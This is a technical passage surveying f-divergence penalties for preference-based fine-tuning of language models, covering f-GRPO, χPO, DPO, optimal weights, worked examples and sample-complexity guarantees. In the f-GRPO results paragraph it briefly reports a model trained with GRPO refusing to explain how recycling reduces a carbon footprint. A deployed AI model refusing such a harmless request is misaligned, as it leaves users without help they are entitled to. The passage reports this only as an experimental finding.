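In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) train the policy to increase an f-divergence between responses with above-average rewards and those with below-average rewards. Their method, f-GRPO, estimates this divergence from a group of sampled responses. The implied reward is still β log w, as under reverse KL, so f doesn't define a penalty for leaving the reference policy.

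Their theory suggests that the choice of f has little effect on the final policy. With unlimited samples and the link functions they recommend, each round restricts the reference policy to the responses that scored above the previous policy's average. In the running example, the first round gives B and C probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the second gives C a probability of 1. The result is the same for every such f and every β, so f can affect only how well real training approximates these steps.

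The experiments on mathematics problems with checkable answers covered two models, three datasets and six divergences. By average rank over five tests, f-GRPO beat standard GRPO in 30 of the 36 comparisons, and no divergence was always best. The purely reward-based methods did much worse in safety training, which used a learned reward model. The smaller model trained with GRPO refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the combined score for safety and usefulness was 38.2 with GRPO and between 37.0 and 54.6 with f-GRPO. Adding a loss on human comparisons raised the score to between 53.3 and 66.3. These results fit the theory, since a method that moves all probability to the highest reward needs an accurate reward.

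### Adding KL to chi-squared

Chi-squared limits large weights, but clipping prevents the inversion that DPO needs. Huang and colleagues solve this by adding reverse KL. Their method, χPO, uses the generator

f(t) = ½(t − 1)² + t log t, with derivative f′(t) = t + log t.

The logarithm goes to −∞ at zero, so every response keeps some probability. Since f″(1) = 2, a given β penalizes small changes twice as strongly as it does under either divergence alone. χPO replaces log w in the DPO loss with w + log w. The full method also clips the difference in implied reward to a fixed range.

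#### The Lambert W function

With s = (r − λ)/β, the optimal weight solves w + log w = s. Taking exponentials gives w·exp(w) = exp(s). The Lambert W function is the inverse of x·exp(x): W(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by its own exponential. For example, W(0) = 0 and W(e) = 1. The weight is therefore

w = W(exp(s)).

W has no elementary formula, but Newton's method converges to it quickly by repeatedly replacing w with w(1 + s − log w)/(1 + w). This form avoids computing exp(s), which can overflow.

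| s | Exponential weight, exp(s) | Mixed weight, W(exp(s)) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 485 million | 17.2 |

When s is large, log w is small compared with w, so w is roughly s − log s and grows almost linearly with s. When s is very negative, w is close to zero and log w ≈ s, so w decays exponentially as s decreases. The slope dw/ds is w/(1 + w), which is close to 1 for large weights, as under chi-squared, and close to w for small ones, as under reverse KL.

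#### Bounds on the weights

The average weight is 1, so at least one response has a weight of at most 1 and another has a weight of at least 1. As before, R is the range of the rewards.

For the largest weight, compare it with a weight of at most 1. The value of w + log w is at most 1 for the smaller weight, and the two values differ by at most R/β. The largest weight therefore satisfies w + log w ≤ 1 + R/β. Its logarithm is not negative, so

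w ≤ 1 + R/β.

For the smallest weight, compare it with a weight of at least 1. This gives w + log w ≥ 1 − R/β, and since w ≤ 1,

w ≥ exp(−R/β).

Huang and colleagues prove both bounds up to constant factors. The upper bound is the same as for chi-squared, and the lower bound is the same as for reverse KL. In the earlier case where C has a reference probability of one in a million, the mixed penalty with β = 0.05 raises C's weight only to about 21.

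#### The running example

At β = 1, the probabilities sum to one for λ ≈ −0.446.

| Response | s | Weight | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.446 | 0.743 | 0.446 |
| B | 1.446 | 1.235 | 0.370 |
| C | 2.446 | 1.837 | 0.184 |

For A, two Newton steps from w = 1 already give w = 0.743. The mean reward is 0.738, the chi-squared divergence 0.063 and the reverse KL 0.058, so the objective is 0.617. The policy lies between the chi-squared and reverse KL policies at β = 2, which assign C a probability of 0.175 and 0.199 respectively.

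As β falls, the mix keeps the probability of the low-reward response A above zero but limits the probability of the high-reward response C. At β = 0.2, the mix gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.026, 0.450 and 0.525. At the comparable β = 0.4, chi-squared alone gives A a probability of zero and C 0.438, while reverse KL alone gives A 0.031 and C 0.777.

#### Any positive share of KL is enough

If γ is the share of KL, the derivative becomes t + γ log t. It goes to −∞ at zero for every γ > 0, so the inversion still works. The weight is

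w = γ W(exp(s/γ)/γ),

which approaches the clipped line max(0, s) as γ goes to zero. The upper bound on the weight stays at 1 + R/β, while the lower one becomes exp(−R/(γβ)). With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.002, 0.567 and 0.431, close to the clipped solution.

A very small γ is harder to use in practice because differences among bad responses then appear as differences between extremely small probabilities, which a network may not learn accurately. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not capture all the practical effects of γ.

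### The guarantee for χPO

The theorem concerns a fixed dataset of n comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy. People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and true rewards lie between 0 and R, with R at least 1. It makes two further assumptions:

- The set Π of policies that the network can represent contains the optimal policy for the mixed penalty and the true reward.
- For every policy in Π, the implied rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V.

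The theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. Let C* be the coverage coefficient of π*, which is one plus twice its chi-squared divergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy's true mean reward falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C* L/n) + βC* + V² e^(4R) L/(βn), where L = log(|Π|/δ)

and |Π| is the number of policies in Π. Standard arguments extend the result to infinite sets. With the best β for a given π*, the bound becomes

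V e^(2R) √(C* L/n).

The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is therefore proportional to C*. Matching the policy that always answers C, which has a coefficient of 10, could take ten times as much data as matching the reference policy. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in Π, even if the target policy is close to the reference.

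The proof has three steps:

1. Minimizing the χPO loss fits an implied reward to the comparisons, which makes its average squared error ε² small under the reference policy.
2. As with inference-time pessimism, the average error under a policy with coverage coefficient C is then at most of order ε√C.
3. The trained policy maximizes its own implied reward minus the mixed penalty, and this penalty offsets the overestimate. If Ĉ is the trained policy's coverage coefficient, the overestimate minus the penalty is of order ε√Ĉ − βĈ/2, which never exceeds ε²/(2β).

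The third step does not use the KL term, which is needed only to make the inversion possible. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a method that has no KL term, learns a separate reward model, and uses a smoothed chi-squared penalty.

The factor e^(2R) makes the bound very loose for large rewards. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this factor, so at R = 5 it is multiplied by e^20, or about 485 million. The factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which people almost always choose a much better response, so it is hard to estimate the exact difference in reward from their choices. The best β again depends on the unknown C*, and a β chosen without it gives a bound larger by a factor of √C*.

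#### An example where DPO fails

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. A safe response has reward ½ and a reference probability of ½. A good response with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0 each have a reference probability of 1/(2n). The fourth has reward 0 and the remaining probability. With n comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither the good nor the bad response appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then swap their values.

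Suppose this happens with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05. DPO gives the bad response a probability of 96% and has a true mean reward of 0.02. χPO gives the bad response a probability of 0.5% and has a true mean reward of 0.50. But DPO reaches 0.47 with β = 0.15, so a better choice of β removes most of the difference in this example. In a more elaborate construction, DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n at every β, compared with 1/√n for χPO.

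The guarantee also requires each response to have a single reward, but people's preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that if the preference model allows this, good coverage of the target policy by the reference policy is not enough for any algorithm to succeed. For this case they propose an iterative version of χPO, which needs a stronger coverage condition.

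### Tests on summarization

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. They started from a version of Pythia with 1 billion parameters and used about 93,000 training pairs. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries of 512 posts with summaries from the dataset. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won, with standard errors over three runs.

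| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods performed about equally well. χPO was much more robust to a small β and to long training, partly because the mixed penalty is stronger than KL at the same β.

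The experiment is also a weaker test of the theory than it appears. The weights sometimes made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues searched over variants of the loss, but they did no comparable search for DPO. Going by the settings they list, only the run with β = 0.05 and two passes used w + log w. The other five apparently used w^(1/4) plus a multiple of log w, which corresponds to an alpha-divergence with α = 1.25 instead of chi-squared. The weights can then be as large as (1 + R/β)⁴, which for R = 1 and β = 0.05 is about 194,000, compared with 21 for w + log w.

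Pipano and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger model already trained to follow instructions. They set β to 0.01 and used standard DPO settings for every method. This time, GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the original model.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 51.8 ± 1.0 |
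| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 45.0 ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7 | 48.3 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.3 |

χPO again held up much better than DPO in long training, though SquaredPO did better still. After one pass, all three were close to 50%, so training had barely improved the summaries. They also scored almost the same on two general tests of chat ability. Both experiments used the same summarization dataset, and neither directly tested whether χPO needs fewer comparisons when the reference policy covers a good policy well.

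## How the optimal policies compare

At β = 1, the three main penalties lead to clearly different policies in the running example.

| Divergence | A | B | C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.950 |
| Reverse KL | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.064 |
| Forward KL | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.480 | 1.208 |

Forward KL seems to favour high rewards most and chi-squared least partly because the penalties differ in strength. The common scaling makes them agree for weights close to 1, but they differ further away. At a weight of 4, the penalty is 4.5β under chi-squared, 2.5β under reverse KL and 1.6β under forward KL. With a smaller β, chi-squared would also reach a mean reward of 1.208. Isolating the effect of f's shape requires adjusting β until the policies are equally good in some respect.

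### Matching the mean reward

Here each β gives a mean reward of exactly 1:

| Divergence | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.9 | 0.267 | 0.467 | 0.267 |
| Reverse KL | 1.116 | 0.310 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| Forward KL | 1.4 | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.350 |

When the mean reward is 1, A and C must be equally likely, which makes β easy to find. For chi-squared, 0.5 + 0.45/β = 1, so β = 0.9. For reverse KL, 0.6 = 0.1 exp(2/β), so β = 2/log 6. For forward KL, 0.6/Z* = 0.1/(Z* − 2), so Z* = 2.4, and β is Z* minus the mean reward, or 1.4.

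The choice of f determines the one remaining quantity, the probability of B. With the chi-squared penalty, the probability removed from A is split equally between B and C. With forward KL, all of it goes to C, and B's probability doesn't change.

None of the three policies is closest to the reference in every sense:

| Policy | Chi-squared divergence | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.278 | 0.251 | 0.256 |
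| Reverse KL | 0.301 | 0.236 | 0.212 |
| Forward KL | 0.365 | 0.250 | 0.198 |

Each policy has the lowest value in its own column because a penalized optimum always has the smallest value of the divergence used in its penalty among policies with the same mean reward. A plot of reward against reverse KL therefore favours the reverse KL penalty by construction, at least for exact optima.

The best policy in practice depends on which responses have the wrong reward. If C's true reward is 0, the true mean reward equals B's probability, so chi-squared does best with 0.467 and forward KL worst with 0.300. If B's true reward is 0 instead, the true mean reward is twice C's probability, and the order reverses, with 0.533 for chi-squared and 0.700 for forward KL. The argument for chi-squared depends on the errors being mostly in responses the reference policy rarely gives.

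There is also no fixed exchange rate between the values of β. For a mean reward of 1.8, reverse KL needs the largest β instead of forward KL:

| Divergence | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.136 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Reverse KL | 0.365 | 0.021 | 0.159 | 0.821 |
| Forward KL | 0.226 | 0.067 | 0.066 | 0.867 |

Published comparisons often use the same β for every f. Daunas and colleagues tested four divergences on a small task, telling handwritten sixes from sevens. At most penalty strengths, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger gave the fewest errors on new images and forward KL gave the most. But their Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger generators have f″(1) = ½, while their KL generators have f″(1) = 1, so at the same β the first two penalize small departures from the reference roughly half as much. The reference distribution was uniform over all models and so not very useful,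 which favoured weak penalties. The weaker penalty may therefore explain some of the advantage of Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger.

### A one-in-a-million response

Suppose the reference policy gives one response with probability q = 0.000001. That response has reward 2, and all others have reward 0.

| Divergence | Its probability at β = 1 | Penalty for raising it to one half | β at which it reaches one half |
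|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 3 in a million | 125,000β | 0.000004 |
| Reverse KL | 7.4 in a million | 6.2β | 0.145 |
| Forward KL | about one half | 0.69β | 1 |

The first two results follow from the weights. The reference policy's mean reward is almost zero, so the chi-squared weight is about 1 + 2 = 3. The reverse KL weight is about e² ≈ 7.4.

For forward KL, let p be the new probability of the rare response. The shift λ equals the mean reward of the optimal policy, which is 2p. The weight β/(λ + β − r) is then 1/(2p − 1), and since p is q times the weight,

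p(2p − 1) = q.

The positive solution is p = (1 + √(1 + 8q))/4, or about ½ + q.

The result hardly depends on q because moving probability p to a few responses gives a forward KL penalty of at most −log(1 − p), however rare those responses are (see the section on forward KL). For a very rare response, the penalty is almost exactly −log(1 − p), so the best p maximizes 2p + log(1 − p), which gives p = ½.

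The example has only two reward levels, so the three policies would be identical if they had the same mean reward. Responses with equal rewards always get equal weights, so the total probability of the high-reward responses determines the whole policy. The same is true for any single prompt where answers are either right or wrong.

When several prompts share the same β, however, f determines how the improvement is distributed among them. For example, suppose β = 1 and the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The reference policy answers an easy question correctly half the time and a hard one 1% of the time.

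| Divergence | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 75% | 2.0% |
| Reverse KL | 73% | 2.7% |
| Forward KL | 71% | 10% |

Chi-squared improves results on the easy question slightly more, but forward KL improves results on the hard one far more. The behaviour that makes forward KL risky with a learned reward model can be an advantage when a checker supplies correct rewards.

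### Large β

As β grows, the choice of f stops mattering. For any smooth f with the common scaling, h(0) = 1 and h′(0) = 1, so a Taylor expansion gives

w(y) = 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β + terms of order 1/β².

The weights must average 1, so λ differs from the reference policy's mean reward r̄ by at most order 1/β. The weight is therefore, to first order, 1 + (r − r̄)/β, the chi-squared weight without clipping. Belousov and Peters obtain the same limit in control problems, either by expanding the penalty or by expanding the exact solution.

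The next term is the first to depend on f. With c = −f‴(1), it is

(c/(2β²)) · [(r(y) − r̄)² − Var(r)].

The constant c is 0 for chi-squared, 1 for reverse KL and 2 for forward KL. This term adds cμ₃/(2β²) to the mean reward, where μ₃ is the average of (r − r̄)³ under the reference policy. In the running example, μ₃ = 0.3 because C's reward is far above the average. At β = 10 the mean rewards are 0.545, 0.546 and 0.548, in the same order, and no probability differs between the policies by more than 0.002.

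"Large" here means large compared with the differences in reward. For the one-in-a-million response, the three weights are 1.10, 1.11 and 1.11 at β = 20, but 1.5, 1.65 and 2 at β = 4. At β = 1 they are 3, 7.4 and 500,000.

Belousov and Peters point out that most iterative algorithms take small steps, so f should have little influence on each step. Over many steps, the resulting policy resembles the reverse KL policy for any smooth f. For example, ten chi-squared updates with β = 10, each using the latest policy as its reference, give A, B and C probabilities of 0.280, 0.390 and 0.330. These are much closer to the reverse KL policy for β = 1 than to the chi-squared policy for β = 1, because the product of many weights of the form 1 + (r − r̄)/β approximates an exponential. A training method that keeps updating its reference policy can therefore lose much of the effect of an unusual f.

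### Small β

The policies also agree as β approaches zero, because they all concentrate on the best response. If the policy that always gives this response has a finite divergence D, its penalized objective is r_max − βD. The optimal policy's objective is at least as high, so its mean reward is within βD of the maximum. Under forward KL, D is infinite, but the earlier bound of β(1 + log(R/β)) also goes to zero.

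If several responses tie for the highest reward, the limit is the reference policy restricted to those responses, because responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference policy.

The policies approach the limit at very different speeds. The table shows how far the mean reward falls short of 2 in the running example:

| Divergence | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
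|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 0.00014 | about 10⁻⁴³ |
| Forward KL | 0.089 | 0.009 |

Under forward KL, the shortfall is about β times the total reference probability of the inferior responses, which is 0.9β here. Chi-squared has the smallest shortfall in this example only because C is fairly common under the reference policy.

### Changing the reward instead of the divergence

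A different f can have the same effect as a different reward. If every weight is positive, *EMA Policy Gradient* shows that the optimal policy for f and reward r is also the reverse KL optimum for the reward

r̃(y) = β log h((r(y) − λ)/β) + constant.

This follows from the fact that reverse KL assigns every policy the implied reward β log w. For the other two penalties,

- forward KL gives r̃ = −β log(Z* − r) + constant, which is a convex function of r;
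- chi-squared gives r̃ = β log(β + r − λ) + constant, which is concave.

Forward KL therefore acts like reverse KL with high rewards stretched, and chi-squared like reverse KL with high rewards compressed. In the running example with β = 1, setting A's reward to zero gives:

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Equivalent to forward KL | 0 | 0.60 | 2.36 |
| Equivalent to chi-squared | 0 | 1.10 | 1.61 |

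The conversion also works between any two generators f₁ and f₂, by replacing r₁ with r₂ = βf₂′(h₁((r₁ − λ₁)/β)) + λ₂. For example, forward KL reproduces the reverse KL policy if the rewards are 0, 1.36 and 1.86.

Daunas and colleagues prove the analogous result for choosing models by their error on training data. In that setting, changing the f-divergence is equivalent to transforming the error, in either direction. They swap the names of the generators in their two worked examples, but the formulas are correct once the reader swaps the names back.

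A transformation computed for one prompt generally can't be reused on another, because it contains λ, which depends on the prompt and on the rewards of all its responses. Consider a second prompt with the same three rewards but reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Under forward KL with β = 1, Z* is 2.757 instead of 2.208, and the equivalent rewards are 0, 0.45 and 1.29. A reward of 2 becomes 2.36 on the first prompt and 1.29 on the second. If a developer applied the first prompt's transformation to the second, C would get a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.79. If a response to the second prompt had a reward of 2.3, the first prompt's formula would be undefined, because it would involve the logarithm of a negative number.

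No fixed transformation can avoid this. Under reverse KL, a fixed transformation would make each weight a function of the response's own reward, divided by a common total. As shown in the section on reverse KL, only reverse KL has optimal policies of that form. A developer who stretches or compresses the rewards by a fixed rule may get useful behaviour, but isn't using another f-divergence. Using the exact transformation requires first finding λ, which already determines the optimal policy.

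The equivalence also holds only at the optimum. The trial policy from the first section falls short of the optimum by 0.010 under forward KL and by 0.014 under reverse KL with the transformed reward. The two objectives have different gradients, so training can pass through different policies even when it ends at the same one. With clipping, the equivalent reward of a dropped response would have to be minus infinity.

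### What an error in the reward costs

So far the rewards were known exactly. Suppose a learner has only an estimate with a small error e(y) for each response, and uses the policy that is optimal for the estimate. A calculation by Wu and colleagues shows that the penalized objective then falls short of its maximum by about

(1/(2β)) Σ_y π_ref(y) h′(s(y)) (e(y) − ē)²,

where s = (r − λ)/β and ē is the average error, with each response counted in proportion to π_ref h′. The loss depends on the square of the error because small changes to an optimal policy have no first-order effect on its objective. Halving all errors therefore cuts the loss to a quarter.

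The factor h′ equals 1/f″(w), which also determined the slope of the weight in the section on alpha-divergences. The next table lists h′ for the three penalties without clipping, along with the loss at β = 1 when the estimate for the best response is 0.1 too high.

| Divergence | h′ | h′/h | Loss, running example | Loss, one-in-a-million response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1 | 1/w | 0.00045 | 0.000000005 |
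| Reverse KL | w | 1 | 0.0011 | 0.00000004 |
| Forward KL | w² | w | 0.0014 | 0.0012 |

The losses in the running example are similar. For the rare response, the forward KL loss is about 30,000 times the reverse KL loss, and the learner has almost no data about that response.

### Learning from new comparisons

Wu and colleagues use this calculation to give guarantees for a general f when the learner can keep collecting human comparisons. Their conditions exclude clipping, which rules out pure chi-squared. They assume that people's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward function is one of N candidates, with values between 0 and 1.

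In each round, their first algorithm fits a reward to all comparisons so far and adds a bonus where the data leave the reward uncertain. It then computes the optimal policy for this optimistic reward. People compare one response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The regret, which is the total shortfall in the penalized objective over T rounds, is with probability at least 1 − δ of order

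(C/β) · d · log(NT/δ).

The Eluder dimension d measures how long new comparisons can keep revealing differences between the candidate rewards. The squared error after t rounds is roughly proportional to 1/t, so its sum over T rounds grows like log T. For rewards linear in known features, d also grows like log T.

The choice of f enters through the sensitivity constant C, the largest value of h′/h over all responses and rewards under consideration. For reverse KL, C is 1. For forward KL, C is the largest weight. If the learner considers the rewards in these examples, that is at least 4.8 in the running example and at least 500,000 with the one-in-a-million response. For chi-squared, h′/h would be 1/w, which grows without limit as a response approaches the clipping point. The ratio gets that large mostly because h is small, since h′ stays at 1.

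The paper's second algorithm avoids computing the bonus. It samples responses mainly in proportion to π_ref h′, which favors responses where an error in the reward would change the policy most. After a large number of rounds T, its shortfall is of order 1/T. The relevant constant is now the largest possible average of h′ under the reference policy, which is 1 for reverse KL. For forward KL, it is the average of w², the coverage coefficient from the section on chi-squared.

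The 1/T rate for forward KL improves on the 1/√n rate that Aminian and colleagues proved. The faster rate supports the suspicion that the slower one came from their proof, though they worked with a fixed dataset.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that the mix of chi-squared and KL has a better constant than reverse KL. For their generator, t log t + (t − 1)², the ratio h′/h is 1/(1 + 2w), which is always below 1. But this generator has f″(1) = 3, so a given β penalizes small changes three times as strongly as under reverse KL. In the common scaling, the ratio is 3/(1 + 2w), which is below 1 only when the weight w is above 1 and approaches 3 as w approaches 0.

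The same problem affects their simulation with ten actions, in which the mix had a smaller shortfall than reverse KL. If both runs used the same nominal β, the stronger penalty alone could explain much of the difference. The simulation is better evidence about sampling, since it compared the two algorithms under the same f and the second did better. Simply sampling from the current best policy was also competitive, probably because that policy is already random.

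### Learning from a fixed dataset

With a fixed dataset, the learner can't collect more data about responses that turn out to matter. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, note that existing theory for the KL penalty required on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the best penalized objective, the same rate as without a penalty. Since the loss depends on the squared error, one would hope to need only about 1/ε.

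Zhao, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2026), ask how well the data must cover the responses to reach this faster rate. Their dataset contains responses from the reference policy with noisy rewards, and they also treat comparisons between pairs of responses. The answer depends on the curvature of f:

| Penalty | Samples needed, up to constants | Must the learner be pessimistic? |
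|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | coverage × log N/(βε) | yes, in their algorithm |
| f with f″ ≥ m > 0 everywhere | log N/(mβε) | no |

N again measures the number of candidate rewards. For reverse KL, coverage measures how much the learner can learn from the data about the responses that the optimal policy uses. Earlier work needed good coverage of every policy to reach the 1/ε rate, but here good coverage of the optimal policy is enough. The algorithm fits the reward by least squares, subtracts from it a term that is larger where data are scarce, and computes the exponential policy from the result.

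Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable under reverse KL. The lower bound contains the largest weight of the optimal policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, this weight can reach exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The upper bound uses a different coverage measure, and the two can differ by a factor of about the number of prompts times the number of responses.

If f is strongly convex, meaning f″ ≥ m > 0 everywhere, then h′ is at most 1/m, so the loss is at most the average squared error under the reference policy, divided by 2mβ. Least squares makes this average small because the data come from the reference policy. The learner can therefore solve the penalized problem with the fitted reward in place of the true one, without pessimism or a coverage condition.

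The alpha-divergences have f″(t) = t^(α−2), so chi-squared (α = 2) is the only one that is strongly convex over all positive weights. The curvature approaches zero for large weights when α < 2 and for small weights when α > 2. The χPO generator adds reverse KL to chi-squared, so it is also strongly convex. Zhao and colleagues point out that KL(π‖π_ref) is itself strongly convex as a function of the policy when distance is measured by total variation, but this weaker property doesn't remove the need for coverage.

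These results concern the penalized objective, which differs for each f. The chi-squared optimum is easy to learn partly because it puts little probability on rare responses, even excellent ones. For the plain mean reward, the number of samples needed grows like 1/ε² under any penalty, since estimating the reward already requires that many.

The faster rate also disappears when the penalty is very weak. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, a 2026 follow-up, places this transition at about β = ε, ignoring logarithms. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, 1/(βε) is 1,000 and 1/ε² is 10,000, so the penalty cuts the data needed by a factor of ten. At β = 0.01 the two rates are equal, and with a smaller β the learner needs about as much data as with no penalty.
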